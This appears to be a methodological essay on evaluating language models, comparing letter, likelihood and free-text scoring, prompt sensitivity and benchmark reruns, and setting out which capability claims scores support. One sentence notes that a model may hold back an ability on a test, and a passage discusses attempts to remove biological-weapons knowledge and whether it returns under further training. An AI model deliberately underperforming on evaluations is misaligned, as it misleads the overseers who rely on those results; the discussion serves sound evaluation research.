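A standard error covers the choice of questions but not the choice of prompt. Gu and colleagues measured the effect of small prompt changes on five models and three tasks. One variant put a parenthesis after each option letter instead of a full stop, added a blank line and replaced "Answer" with "Correct answer". Another replaced three of the five solved examples, and a third combined both sets of changes. Across the original prompt and the three variants, the largest difference in any model's score on a task was 2.8 points (14 of 500 questions), for the small model Pythia-1B on OpenBookQA.

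All of these prompts were sensible, and Gu and colleagues expect larger effects from rare symbols as option labels or from randomly chosen examples. They also cite *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar and colleagues, 2023) for differences of as much as 80% on one task from formatting and examples. That is a worst case, but realistic prompts can also cause large losses. Llama 3.1 8B lost 16 points on MMLU when the options came before the question.

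Scores from different teams vary more than the OLMES variants did. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, reran the benchmark on 25 models and compared the results with the developers' own figures. They gave every model the same five examples per subject and read the letter from the written answer. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Developer's score | Rerun |
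|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| Yi 34B | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 |

The median difference between the developers' figures and the rerun was 1.2 points. The largest was 5.0, far more than sampling error would explain on a test of this size. All eight closed models scored lower in the rerun, by an average of 3.1 points, while 13 of the 17 open-weight models scored slightly higher. Claude 2.1 scored higher than Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen1.5 72B and Yi 34B in the developers' figures but lower than all three in the rerun.

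The developers' figures may still be right. Some developers of closed models used their own prompts, and the published scores for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 came from internal versions that outsiders couldn't test. Mai and Liang also had to change their standard prompt for the Claude models, because the service for Claude 2 accepted only its own conversation format and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until they told it to write a single letter. The same prompt can also suit some models better than others. Even so, a gap of 2 or 3 points between MMLU scores from different teams is too small to be informative. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 71.8% in Google's paper, 70.0% in the rerun and 65.2% in a third group's test, all with five examples in the prompt.

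### Four ways of answering, side by side

Larger changes in the way of asking move scores more. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 36 instruction-tuned models on the same questions in four ways, with no solved examples. They compared the likelihoods of the candidate answers, told the model to respond only with "Final answer:" and its answer (strict), let it write freely before ending in that format (soft), or gave no instruction about format (free). The table shows average accuracy in percent. ASDiv is a set of elementary word problems, and the four tests from CoQA to SQuAD ask for answers found in a passage.

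| Task | Likelihood | Strict | Soft | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 65.0 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 | 75.0 |
| MMLU | 39.9 | 59.4 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 33.2 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| GPQA | 25.9 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 21.1 | 38.0 | 44.3 | 42.6 |
| CoQA | – | 71.3 | 76.5 | 86.7 |
| HotpotQA | – | 66.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| DROP | – | 48.4 | 60.2 | 64.5 |
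| SQuAD | – | 44.7 | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K | – | 43.1 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| ASDiv | – | 68.2 | 81.5 | 82.1 |
| MATH | – | 49.3 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2024 | – | 18.1 | 19.8 | 18.1 |

On MMLU, scoring a strict written answer instead of likelihoods raises accuracy by 19.5 points, and allowing reasoning adds only 2.6 more. On GSM8K, by contrast, allowing reasoning raises written-answer accuracy by 30.5 points. This fits the earlier finding that chain-of-thought helps mainly with calculation.

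It is unclear whether the models in the likelihood column saw the answer options. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues write that they appended each candidate answer to the prompt. Their basic multiple-choice prompt lists the options, and they describe no separate prompt for likelihood scoring, so the models may have seen the full list. However, the likelihood scores of 46.3% on ARC-Challenge and 39.9% on MMLU are close to the averages of 41.5% and 40.1% that Lee and colleagues got with the options hidden. They are also too low to fit the pattern Gu and colleagues describe, in which scoring the answer texts with the options in view usually gives results between those of likelihood scoring and letter scoring. The models differ between the studies, so this is only indirect evidence that the options were hidden.

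The strict column has a problem too, because many models probably worked through the harder problems despite being told to give only the answer. The models averaged 18.1% on AIME under this instruction, although its problems are hard for strong school students and its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They also did better on MATH than on the much easier GSM8K. If they did reason, the 10.9 points that models gain on MATH when allowed to reason understate what reasoning contributes. The limit of 2,048 tokens per response also lowers the soft and free scores on hard mathematics.

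Removing the format instruction helped most on the passage tests, by as much as 11.4 points on HotpotQA. The soft prompt required an exact quotation from the passage, which a model can get wrong even if it understands the passage. Lenient marking may also help free responses, because a longer reply is more likely to contain something a judge accepts.

### Letter scoring against likelihood scoring

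Lee and colleagues compared 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. The first three columns of numbers show their averages without solved examples. The last column shows the average gap with five solved examples, calculated from the paper's results for each model. A positive gap means letter scoring did better.

| Task | Letters (%) | Likelihood (%) | Gap (points) | Gap with five examples |
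|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 | +26.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 | +5.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 | +30.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 | +10.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 | +18.4 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 | −4.1 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 | −0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 | −7.4 |

Lee and colleagues treated the models as a sample and found that the average gap without examples in the prompt differed significantly from zero on every task (p < 0.001). Most of the models come in pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests, but the gaps are too large for this to matter much.

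They explain the pattern by the form of the task. In HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande the model continues a text, as it was trained to do, while in the other five tasks it compares options. The last column makes this explanation less convincing, because adding five examples to the prompt leaves the form of a task unchanged but removes nearly all of the gap on PIQA and most of it on CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag. The tests without examples must therefore have measured, in large part, whether the model understood what kind of answer to give.

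On CommonsenseQA, adding five examples lowered the letter score of Llama 3.2 1B from 51.7% to 29.6% but raised its likelihood score from 39.2% to 58.1%. Which method gave the higher score therefore depended on the number of examples.

### Weak and strong models

A model's strength can change both the size and the direction of the gap, an effect hidden by averages over many models. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models both ways, with five examples. Six of them appear below, with accuracy in percent.

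| Model | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, likelihood | HellaSwag, letters | HellaSwag, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 79.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 50.0 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 63.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

The weakest models score near chance when they must answer with a letter, even on questions they can partly answer. The most extreme case is Falcon-7B, which scores 25.3% on ARC-Easy by letter and 80.6% by likelihood. Likelihood scoring instead understates the strongest model, Llama 3 70B, which gets 31.0% of ARC-Challenge wrong by likelihood but only 6.3% wrong by letter.

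A model can also learn to use the letters partway through training. OLMo-7B-0424 began to beat chance on lettered MMLU questions after about 400 billion tokens. Its letter score then overtook its likelihood score, which levelled off, and the model finished at 54.4% with letters and 42.4% with likelihoods. It had mostly learned to answer in a new format, but a developer who saw only the letter scores might think it had suddenly acquired knowledge of 57 subjects.

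OLMES deals with this by running both methods and keeping the higher score for each model and task. This raises Falcon-7B's score without lowering Llama 3 70B's, but it biases scores slightly upward when the two methods are about equally good. If both have the same true accuracy and independent errors of 1.5 points, the bias averages about 0.8 points. OLMES also fixes the number of examples at five, which lowers the scores of models such as Llama 3.2 1B. That model scores 38.2% on MMLU under OLMES, but Lee and colleagues measured 42.3% using answer letters and no examples.

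Bondielli and colleagues tested 95 models, ranging from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 questions from ten datasets. They compared two ways of getting an answer: prompting the model to write a letter, and ranking statements by perplexity. As model size increased, accuracy with the perplexity ranking improved slowly and stayed within a fairly narrow band, while accuracy with written answers rose steeply, roughly in line with the logarithm of size. Small models often did better with the ranking, but large ones did far better with written answers. Instruction-tuned models reached the crossover at a smaller size than base models.

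Their control experiment, the preliminary check on 51 models with all the options in the prompt, helps to explain this. The slopes for likelihood accuracy and prompted accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.58), so reading answers from probabilities doesn't by itself flatten the curve. The curve flattens when the evaluator removes the list of options and rewrites them as statements. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, and the two scores correlated at only 0.54, so an evaluator can't substitute one for the other.

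Bondielli and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to act on its preferences and changes the preferences themselves much less. This is plausible, but their measure, perplexity, may also hide some improvement because it averages over every token in a statement, including the words that all the candidates share. Suppose a model finds the right answer about seven times as probable as a wrong one, and each statement has 20 tokens. The average log-probability per token then differs by only 0.1, and a small difference in length or phrasing can reverse the order. Bondielli and colleagues had language models check the statements. Two models judged that 99% of a sample of 900 kept the original meaning, and one judged that 95% of the questions had statements with a shared structure. Gross errors are therefore unlikely, but neither check removes the advantage of an answer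 whose wording is easy to predict.

### Why studies disagree about HellaSwag

Lee and colleagues found that letter scoring gave accuracy 36.4 points lower than likelihood scoring on HellaSwag, while Gu and colleagues found the two methods almost level for Llama 3 70B. The prompts explain much of this difference. Lee and colleagues' prompt without examples contained "Context:", the start of the story, four lettered endings and then "Completion:". It didn't tell the model to choose a letter, and the natural text after "Completion:" is the rest of the story. Ten of the 22 models scored between 25.1% and 25.9%, which is what a model gets by picking the same letter almost every time. Adding one solved example raised Qwen3-14B's score from 26.9% to 87.0%, above its likelihood score of 75.6%. One example can't have taught the model common sense, so the prompt must have caused the low score.

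Two pairs of nearly identical models allow a closer comparison. Gu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1, and Lee and colleagues tested the slightly later Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. When Gu and colleagues ran both versions of each model, the scores on these three tasks differed by no more than half a point. The table gives accuracy in percent with five examples in the prompt. All likelihood scores use the per-token rule.

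| Task and method | Llama, Gu | Llama, Lee | Mistral, Gu | Mistral, Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, letters | 79.3 | 80.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, likelihood | 56.8 | 46.5 | 58.9 | 49.5 |
| MMLU, letters | 66.6 | 66.8 | 64.0 | 63.2 |
| MMLU, likelihood | 50.8 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| HellaSwag, letters | 63.8 | 56.1 | 71.5 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag, likelihood | 80.3 | 78.7 | 81.0 | 79.8 |

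The two teams' letter scores on ARC-Challenge and MMLU agree to within a point, but their likelihood scores on ARC-Challenge differ by about 10 points. For likelihood scoring, Lee and colleagues used the bare question, while Gu and colleagues wrote "Question:" before it and "Answer:" after it. On HellaSwag, where both teams used the bare text, the likelihood scores nearly agree. This is fairly good evidence that the two cue words account for most of the difference on ARC-Challenge, although the teams also used different examples.

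The two papers' letter scores on HellaSwag differ by 8 points for Llama and 28 for Mistral. Gu and colleagues told the model to "Choose the best continuation" and picked their examples by hand to balance the correct letters. Lee and colleagues kept "Completion:" and averaged over five random draws of examples. Because both the instruction and the examples differed, it's unclear how much each contributed to the gap.

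Normalisation matters less on HellaSwag, where dividing by characters instead of tokens adds 1 to 2 points for these models, than on OpenBookQA. Gu and colleagues found that PMI raised the OpenBookQA likelihood score of Llama 3 8B from 50.0% to 56.2% and that of Mistral 7B from 50.0% to 61.0%. Part of the 30-point lead that letters have on this task in the study by Lee and colleagues therefore comes from that study's use of the per-token rule.

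With a clear prompt, a strong enough model can also score higher on HellaSwag by answering with a letter than under likelihood scoring. In a longer list of 40 models, Gu and colleagues report higher letter scores for four, including Qwen2.5 72B, which reached 97.5%. Lee and colleagues, using five examples, found higher letter scores for eight of 22 models, and seven of those eight were from the Qwen3 family. Most of the models tested therefore score higher on HellaSwag with likelihood scoring, but not because its questions are unsuited to letter answers.

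### Choosing a format for each question

Because the better method might vary by question as well as by task, Lee and colleagues used a small classifier to choose between letters and likelihoods for each question. They first trained it on human labels, which assigned a question to likelihood scoring when an option could complete it as a sentence. This lowered average accuracy on eight of nine tasks compared with using the better method throughout, including by 17.0 points on OpenBookQA. The form of a question is therefore a poor guide to the method that suits it, which is further evidence against explaining the gaps by form.

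Lee and colleagues then trained the classifier on which method had worked for the model itself. Average accuracy exceeded the better method's by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. They conclude that using a fixed format underestimates what models can do.

However, they list "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If this means the correct answer, the classifier can use it to pick the scoring method. Llama 3.2 1B scores 49.1% on PIQA by letters, about what it would score by always choosing the same letter. Suppose it always chooses A. The classifier can then send every question whose correct answer is A to letter scoring, which gets them all right, and the rest to likelihood scoring, which gets 76.7% right. The expected accuracy is 50% + 50% × 76.7%, or 88.3%, and the reported figure is 88.4%. For HellaSwag, the same calculation gives 25% + 75% × 62.7%,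 or 72.0%, and the reported figure is 71.8%. The match is so close that the answer key probably explains most of the gains, so they are not good evidence of hidden ability.

### Points, tens of points and changed rankings

The table sorts the changes by how much they usually shift a single model's accuracy. The figures come mostly from open-weight models without extended reasoning, because few developers of closed models allow likelihood scoring.

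| Change | Usual movement | When it is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or examples, within sensible prompts | Up to 3 points | Odd labels, unbalanced examples, options before the question |
| Another team's run of the same method | 1 to 5 points | Closed models that need special prompts |
| Permission to reason, on knowledge questions | 0 to 3 points | Questions that need calculation |
| Permission to reason, on mathematics | 10 to 30 points | Models that obey an answer-only instruction |
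| Letters instead of likelihoods | 20 to 35 points, up or down | Weak models, which can lose over 50 |
| A first solved example | A few points | Prompts that don't make the task clear, where it can add 60 |
| Removing the options and asking for free text | 20 to 40 points | Strict marking of the free answers |

A new method that adds 20 points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Two models trade places only when their scores change by amounts that differ by more than the original gap between them. On average over the ten OLMES tasks, Llama 3 70B ranks first and Mistral 7B second under both letter scoring and likelihood scoring, because both are strong models that can use the letters.

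Mid-ranked models easily change order between letter and likelihood scoring, because some have learned the letter format and others have not. StableLM2-1.6B beats Falcon-7B by 24.3 points on the ten-task average with letters but loses to it by 3.5 with likelihoods. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo-7B-0424 is 14.3 points ahead of Llama 2 7B with letters and 3.0 behind with likelihoods. The 2023 leaderboard dispute arose partly for the same reason, since the weakest models could hardly use the letters.

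A method can also hide a difference between models without reversing their order. Hugging Face's leaderboard used likelihood scoring for ARC-Challenge and gave Llama 2 13B 59.4% and Llama 3 8B 60.2%, which looks like a tie. Meta used answer letters and reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources labeled the test ARC-Challenge with 25 examples, so readers couldn't tell from the label that the methods differed.

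Rankings are least reliable when models are tested with different methods. Google announced an MMLU score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra and compared it with GPT-4's 86.4%. GPT-4 had answered directly after seeing five examples. Gemini Ultra had written several chains of thought for each question, and its score used the majority answer when enough of them agreed. With five examples and direct answers, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which put it 2.7 points behind GPT-4 instead of 3.6 points ahead.

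## Which capability claims a score supports, and what to report

A capability claim, such as "this model knows school science", is about a model. A score records what happened when an evaluator put certain questions to the model in a certain way. Getting from the score to the claim takes an argument:

1. If a model has an ability, the ability should show under any elicitation method that suits the model and calls on that ability.
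2. A score depends on the model, the questions and the method.
3. When two suitable methods give different results for the same model and questions, and the gap is larger than chance would produce, the difference in method must explain the gap.
4. So a claim that holds under one suitable method and fails under another was partly about the method.

Often, narrowing the claim is enough. Falcon-7B scored 80.6% on ARC-Easy with likelihood scoring, but 25.3%, about chance, when it had to answer with an option's letter. Together, these results are compatible with the claim that Falcon-7B has learned a good deal of school science, but not with the claim that it can pass a school science exam, because exams usually have lettered options.

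### Two objections

One objection is that different methods measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Hu and Levy (2023) make a good case for this in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. An evaluator can test grammar directly by checking whether a model gives "the keys are" a higher probability than "the keys is", or can ask the model which phrase is grammatical. Asking the model requires the same knowledge of grammar, plus the ability to answer questions about language. Hu and Levy found that models generally did worse when asked, and that the two kinds of result agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. They conclude that failure on such prompts isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammar. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024)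 makes the related point that the extra demands of a test can hide what small models can do.

This objection is right that two percentages shouldn't be expected to match when one test requires an extra skill. But it doesn't justify a broad claim, because if two methods measure different abilities, researchers have to specify which ability they mean. Bondielli and colleagues draw much the same conclusion from their 95 models, and warn against treating prompting and likelihood methods as interchangeable.

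The other objection is that we can't learn what a model knows from a method it can't use. This is also true, and it is why the argument refers to suitable methods. But an evaluator could protect any claim by calling every low-scoring method unsuitable, so suitability needs a check that doesn't depend on the disputed score. For a lettered format, the evaluator could list four lettered words and ask for the letter next to "iron". If the model fails, it can't use the format, and its low score is uninformative. If it passes, and few of its responses are unreadable or cut off, a low score on the real questions does count against the claim.

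### "The model can do it"

Success with one suitable method is enough to support this claim, provided that nothing else explains the success. Random guessing is the obvious alternative explanation, but beating chance can be too low a bar. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of biology that is relevant to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. The 6.9-billion-parameter model they trained scored 50%, which is twice the chance level but only about 4 points better than a rule that requires no biology.

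To deal with this, they made two stricter versions of the test. One has the 868 questions left after removing those that three other models could guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions for likelihood scoring with the options hidden. It leaves out questions that make sense only with a list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

The claim should also match what the model had to do. A multiple-choice score supports a claim about picking the right answer from a list. Raman and colleagues found that large models lost 30 to 40 points without the options, so a claim that a model can produce the answer needs a free-text test.

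### "The model cannot do it"

A failure can have many causes besides a lack of ability, so this claim needs much more evidence. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, compared the OLMo 2 models with others on ten benchmarks. Their table gives these scores for three sizes of Qwen 3, in percent:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.8 | 76.8 | 50.6 | 66.6 |
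| Qwen 3 14B | 87.3 | 80.7 | 55.7 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 34.0 | 83.3 | 60.7 | 68.9 |

The largest model leads on the other two tests, so its low score on grade-school mathematics is hard to believe. The method probably failed for this model, perhaps in reading its answers. The error would also matter for the overall ranking, because if the 32B model had matched the 14B model on GSM8K, its average would have been 74.3, the highest of the three.

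In another table, Walsh and colleagues handled a similar problem better. The reasoning model QwQ 32B sometimes gave its answer only inside its thinking text, which their software removed before marking. They left its scores on the two affected tests blank, which is more useful than reporting a low number that readers may take for a lack of knowledge.

An evaluator should try hard to make a model succeed at a task before claiming that it can't. O'Brien and colleagues tried prompts with 16 solved examples, adversarial prompts, direct interference with the model's internal activity, and further training on the subject, but they point out that such attacks give only a lower bound on what a model might do in the worst case.

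The model must also be trying, because a low score looks the same whether a model lacks an ability or holds it back.

For these reasons, the evidence usually supports no more than "the model scored at chance under these four methods." The number of attempts also matters, because a model that fails 100 independent attempts at a task could still have a success rate of about 3%, which may be too high if the task is dangerous.

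### "Model A beats model B"

Comparing two models requires testing both with the same method, or at least searching equally thoroughly for a method that suits each. The gap between their scores must be larger than noise, and the comparison is much more convincing if the same model scores higher under a second suitable method.

A statistically significant gap between two scores doesn't by itself show that one model is better, especially if the scores come from different methods. In the mathematics benchmark by Raimondi and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B scored 89.4% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.5% on the same 1,500 questions. The standard error of this 2.9-point gap is about 1.2 points if the two sets of results are unrelated, and probably less because the questions were the same, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But Qwen was scored by likelihood and Gemini by the option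 number it wrote, and this difference in method could easily account for the gap.

The closed models may also have reasoned before answering, whereas likelihood scoring gave the open models no chance to. The closed models had to write only a single number inside a tag, but Ku found with GPT-5 that telling a reasoning model to give only the answer doesn't stop it from reasoning first.

The researchers could fix this by giving all eight models the closed models' prompt, since the open models can also write an option number. They could still report likelihood scores in a separate table. Comparisons within each group are already more reliable. Qwen3-Coder's 19-point lead over Llama 3.1 8B, for example, comes from one method and is far too large to be noise.

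### "The ability grows with scale" or "appears suddenly"

A method that demands an extra skill can make steady growth look sudden. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of four-option questions and manages to match an answer to its letter with probability B. If it guesses at random whenever either step fails, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × K × B

Here are three invented models of increasing size:

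| Model | Known answers (K) | Correct matching (B) | Accuracy with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Medium | 50% | 10% | 28.8% |
| Large | 60% | 90% | 65.5% |

Knowledge grows by 10 points at each step, but the lettered score barely moves and then leaps by 37 points.

A claim that a capability grows with model size therefore needs a scoring method that works at every size, and a claim that it appears suddenly needs a second method that shows the jump at the same size. Bondielli and colleagues found that the size at which models' written answers become more accurate than their likelihood rankings depends on the test. It was larger for SciQ, a set of science questions, than for OpenBookQA. Likelihood ranking reached 65% to 85% accuracy on SciQ, so written answers had to be more accurate to overtake it.

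The likelihood method can mislead in the other direction, since small differences in wording can hide improvement. Bondielli and colleagues found that for most of their models, the best and second-best statements had nearly the same perplexity. They also had no training-length data for many models, so they couldn't separate the effect of model size from that of more training text.

### "The training added knowledge"

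An intervention may change a model's knowledge or only how well it handles the test. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) had small Gemma 4 models write their own practice questions from topic names alone. One copy of the model then received a proposed solution and guided the training of another copy that received only the question. They tested the models with thinking off, reading the answer from probabilities, and with thinking on, reading it from the written text. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training.

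| Model and mode | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, thinking off | 37.5 → 47.7 | 28.8 → 32.8 | 48.7 → 56.2 |
| E2B, thinking on | 69.9 → 71.1 | 27.8 → 34.3 | 63.1 → 65.6 |
| E4B, thinking off | 54.3 → 61.9 | 30.3 → 36.4 | 53.7 → 58.2 |
| E4B, thinking on | 76.0 → 80.1 | 43.9 → 48.0 | 80.9 → 83.0 |

The paper's introduction highlights the 10.2-point gain on MMLU in the first row, which was measured with thinking off. With thinking on, the same training added 1.2 points. Sick and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to having less room for improvement, but that doesn't fully explain the difference for the smaller model, because training removed 16% of its errors with thinking off and only 4% with thinking on. Before training, the model could already answer 69.9% of the questions with thinking on, so much of the 10.2-point gain probably came from getting better at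 answering without thinking.

For the larger model, E4B, the claim of general improvement is stronger. Training removed about 17% of its MMLU errors in both modes.

Other experiments in the paper help show where the gain came from. When the guiding copy saw a solution to a different problem on the same topic, the smaller model still gained 2.7 points on MMLU. Training on commonsense and arithmetic topics, with no MMLU topics, added 5.1 points. Controls like these are an easy way to find out how much of a gain doesn't depend on the subject matter. Sick and colleagues say the method can only amplify knowledge the model already has.

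They also tested a base model, Qwen3-4B, and argue that because they read its answers from probabilities, its gains can't come from better formatting. This method rules out extraction errors, but the gains could still come from better use of the answer letters, which is a separate skill.

### "The training removed knowledge"

To produce models without dangerous biological knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents on the subject out of the training data and trained from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they took an ordinary model and applied circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on that subject.

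Which approach looked better depended on the format, so a team that used only one format could have confidently picked either approach. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering gave slightly lower scores under likelihood scoring, where the filtered models were at chance.

Further training distinguished the two more clearly. When the researchers trained the models on general encyclopedia text unrelated to biology, the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since such text couldn't have taught the missing facts, the circuit-broken model must have kept much of its knowledge. Training on the dangerous subject itself is a tougher test but harder to interpret, because a model that recovers may be learning the facts for the first time. The filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps,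 or about 300 million tokens.

A model's score on a knowledge test can rise without the model knowing more. In one failed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach filtered models false biology, which should have lowered their scores or left them unchanged, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that biology-flavored text helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

The filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could use facts they hadn't learned. This matters if a user can give the model a search tool. The evidence supports the claim that the model knows little about the subject, but not that it can't help with it.

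### Which result to report

Evaluators who run several methods must still decide which scores go in the main table. The simplest policy, and the best for rankings, is to use one fixed method for every model, provided it works with all of them. Raza and colleagues propose a weaker version, in which each test has a set method and probabilities are the default where available. This is sensible for evaluating a single model, but in comparisons it tends to produce the split seen in Raimondi and colleagues' table. If evaluators then keep the two kinds of score apart, as Raza and colleagues advise, they can't compare the models unless someone also runs a common method on all of them.

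The OLMES standard from Gu and colleagues keeps the better of the letter and likelihood scores, and Walsh and colleagues follow the same rule for OLMo 2. The rule suits developers tracking a base model through training. It also suits claims that a model can't do a task, since a low score should never come from a poor choice of format. But two models' scores in the same column may come from different formats. OLMES marks every score that came from letters, so readers can see which format was used.

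Someone choosing a model for a product should care most about scores from the method closest to how the product will use the model. A tutoring service whose students type questions needs a score for free-text answers, measured at the effort setting it will pay for, and has little reason to care about likelihoods. A free-text score is a bad guide to a base model's potential, because a model that scores poorly can still do well after further training.

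Reporting every result as a range omits the least information, but the scores in the range need to be labeled by method. Published ARC-Challenge scores for Mistral 7B, collected by Gu and colleagues, run from 54.9% to 78.6%. The low scores come mostly from likelihood scoring and the high one from multiple-choice prompts answered by letter, so the range isn't a confidence interval and its midpoint has no particular meaning. A reader who knows which method produced each score can use the one that fits their question.

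For most purposes, a good compromise is to name a main method that fits the claim before the run starts, and to report a second method's score beside the main one. If the two scores lead to different conclusions, the report should note this next to the claim.

### How picking the best score inflates it

Keeping the highest of several scores tends to overstate accuracy. If several methods have the same true accuracy, their measured scores will still differ by chance, and the highest score will be the one that benefited most from luck.

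The size of the effect follows from the paired standard error. Errors that all the methods share, such as an easy draw of questions, don't affect which one wins. If the standard error of the gap between any two methods is g, the part that each method has to itself is g/√2, and the expected inflation is approximately

inflation = c × g/√2

where c is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal values, for k methods. It is 0.56 for two methods, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The next table assumes that any two methods disagree about whether the model is right on 14% of the questions, as in the earlier worked example.

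| Methods tried | Inflation on 198 questions (points) | Inflation on 1,000 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

These are small compared with the gap between letter and likelihood scoring, but not compared with the gaps between leading models. A developer who tries twenty prompts on its own model and one on a rival's can expect a lead of 3.5 points on the 198-question GPQA Diamond, even if the models are equally good. The inflation nearly disappears when one method is clearly better than the rest.

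A held-out split prevents this. The evaluator chooses the method on one set of questions and reports its score on another. Luck on the first set can still affect which method is chosen, but it can't raise the reported score. Walsh and colleagues split GSM8K this way. When they noticed their model was weak at mathematics, they used 200 of the 1,319 questions to develop better training data and reported results only on the other 1,119. At 75% accuracy, using the smaller set raises the standard error only slightly, from about 1.2 to 1.3 points.

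The OLMo 2 developers also kept three whole benchmarks unseen until the models were finished. They ask other developers to declare which tests they monitor during development, because they know that OLMo 2 had no tuning on the held-out tests but can't guarantee the same for the competitors in their comparison.

Splitting a test loses more precision when the test is small. A score of 50% has a standard error of 3.6 points on all of GPQA Diamond and 5.0 points on half of it. The evaluator can recover some of that precision by choosing the method on the first half and scoring on the second, then swapping the halves and averaging the two scores. Or the evaluator can choose the method on a similar test and keep all of the small one for scoring.

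The same caution applies to training settings. Sick and colleagues compared different numbers of training rounds, amounts of data and other settings on MMLU, and their defaults are the ones that scored highest. Their main result, 47.7%, is the score with those defaults. Scores varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so choosing the highest-scoring settings probably explains no more than a point or so of the 10.2-point gain. It could explain much of the 1.5-point advantage of seven rounds over twelve.

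### What official rules and system cards require

Official rules leave most of these choices to the evaluator. According to Raza and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act sets obligations for documentation, model evaluation and adversarial testing, and international standards cover risk management. But these frameworks don't usually require a common set of measurements, so a developer could presumably meet a general duty to evaluate with any of the methods described here.

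Raza and colleagues propose to fill the gap with an evidence package for each evaluation, containing the original scores, text-generation settings, random seeds, confidence intervals and checks for leaked test questions. They also want evaluators to reword prompts to see whether scores change, and to check answer extraction against a sample marked by hand. The list is good, though it is a research proposal rather than official guidance.

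Their rating scale is less convincing because it converts raw accuracy into five grades without accounting for chance. Anything from 40% up to 60% counts as "adequate", so a model that guesses at random on a two-option test would get that grade.

In system cards, the reports published with new models, developers are careful about claiming that a model lacks an ability when the stakes are high. O'Brien and colleagues quote three system cards from 2025. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic training to make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the following months might reach a critical level. Anthropic and OpenAI acted without first establishing that their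 models had the dangerous ability, which is the right approach when it is so hard to prove that a model lacks one.

Developers disclose their methods less consistently. Several had mentioned filtering harmful material from training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Without knowing how the developers checked, outsiders can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or merely fails in one question format.

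### A checklist, and one score rewritten

A published score should come with the following:

1. **The claim.** What the score is meant to show, in words that match the task the model performed.
2. **The model.** Its exact version and host, whether it is a base, instruction-tuned or reasoning model, its effort setting and the average number of tokens it used.
3. **The test.** The version, the number of questions, any questions removed and why, and the chance level.
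4. **The prompt.** The full text, including solved examples, and the order of the options.
5. **The reading of the answer.** For probabilities, which texts the evaluator scored and with what normalisation. For written text, the extraction rule and the result of a check by hand.
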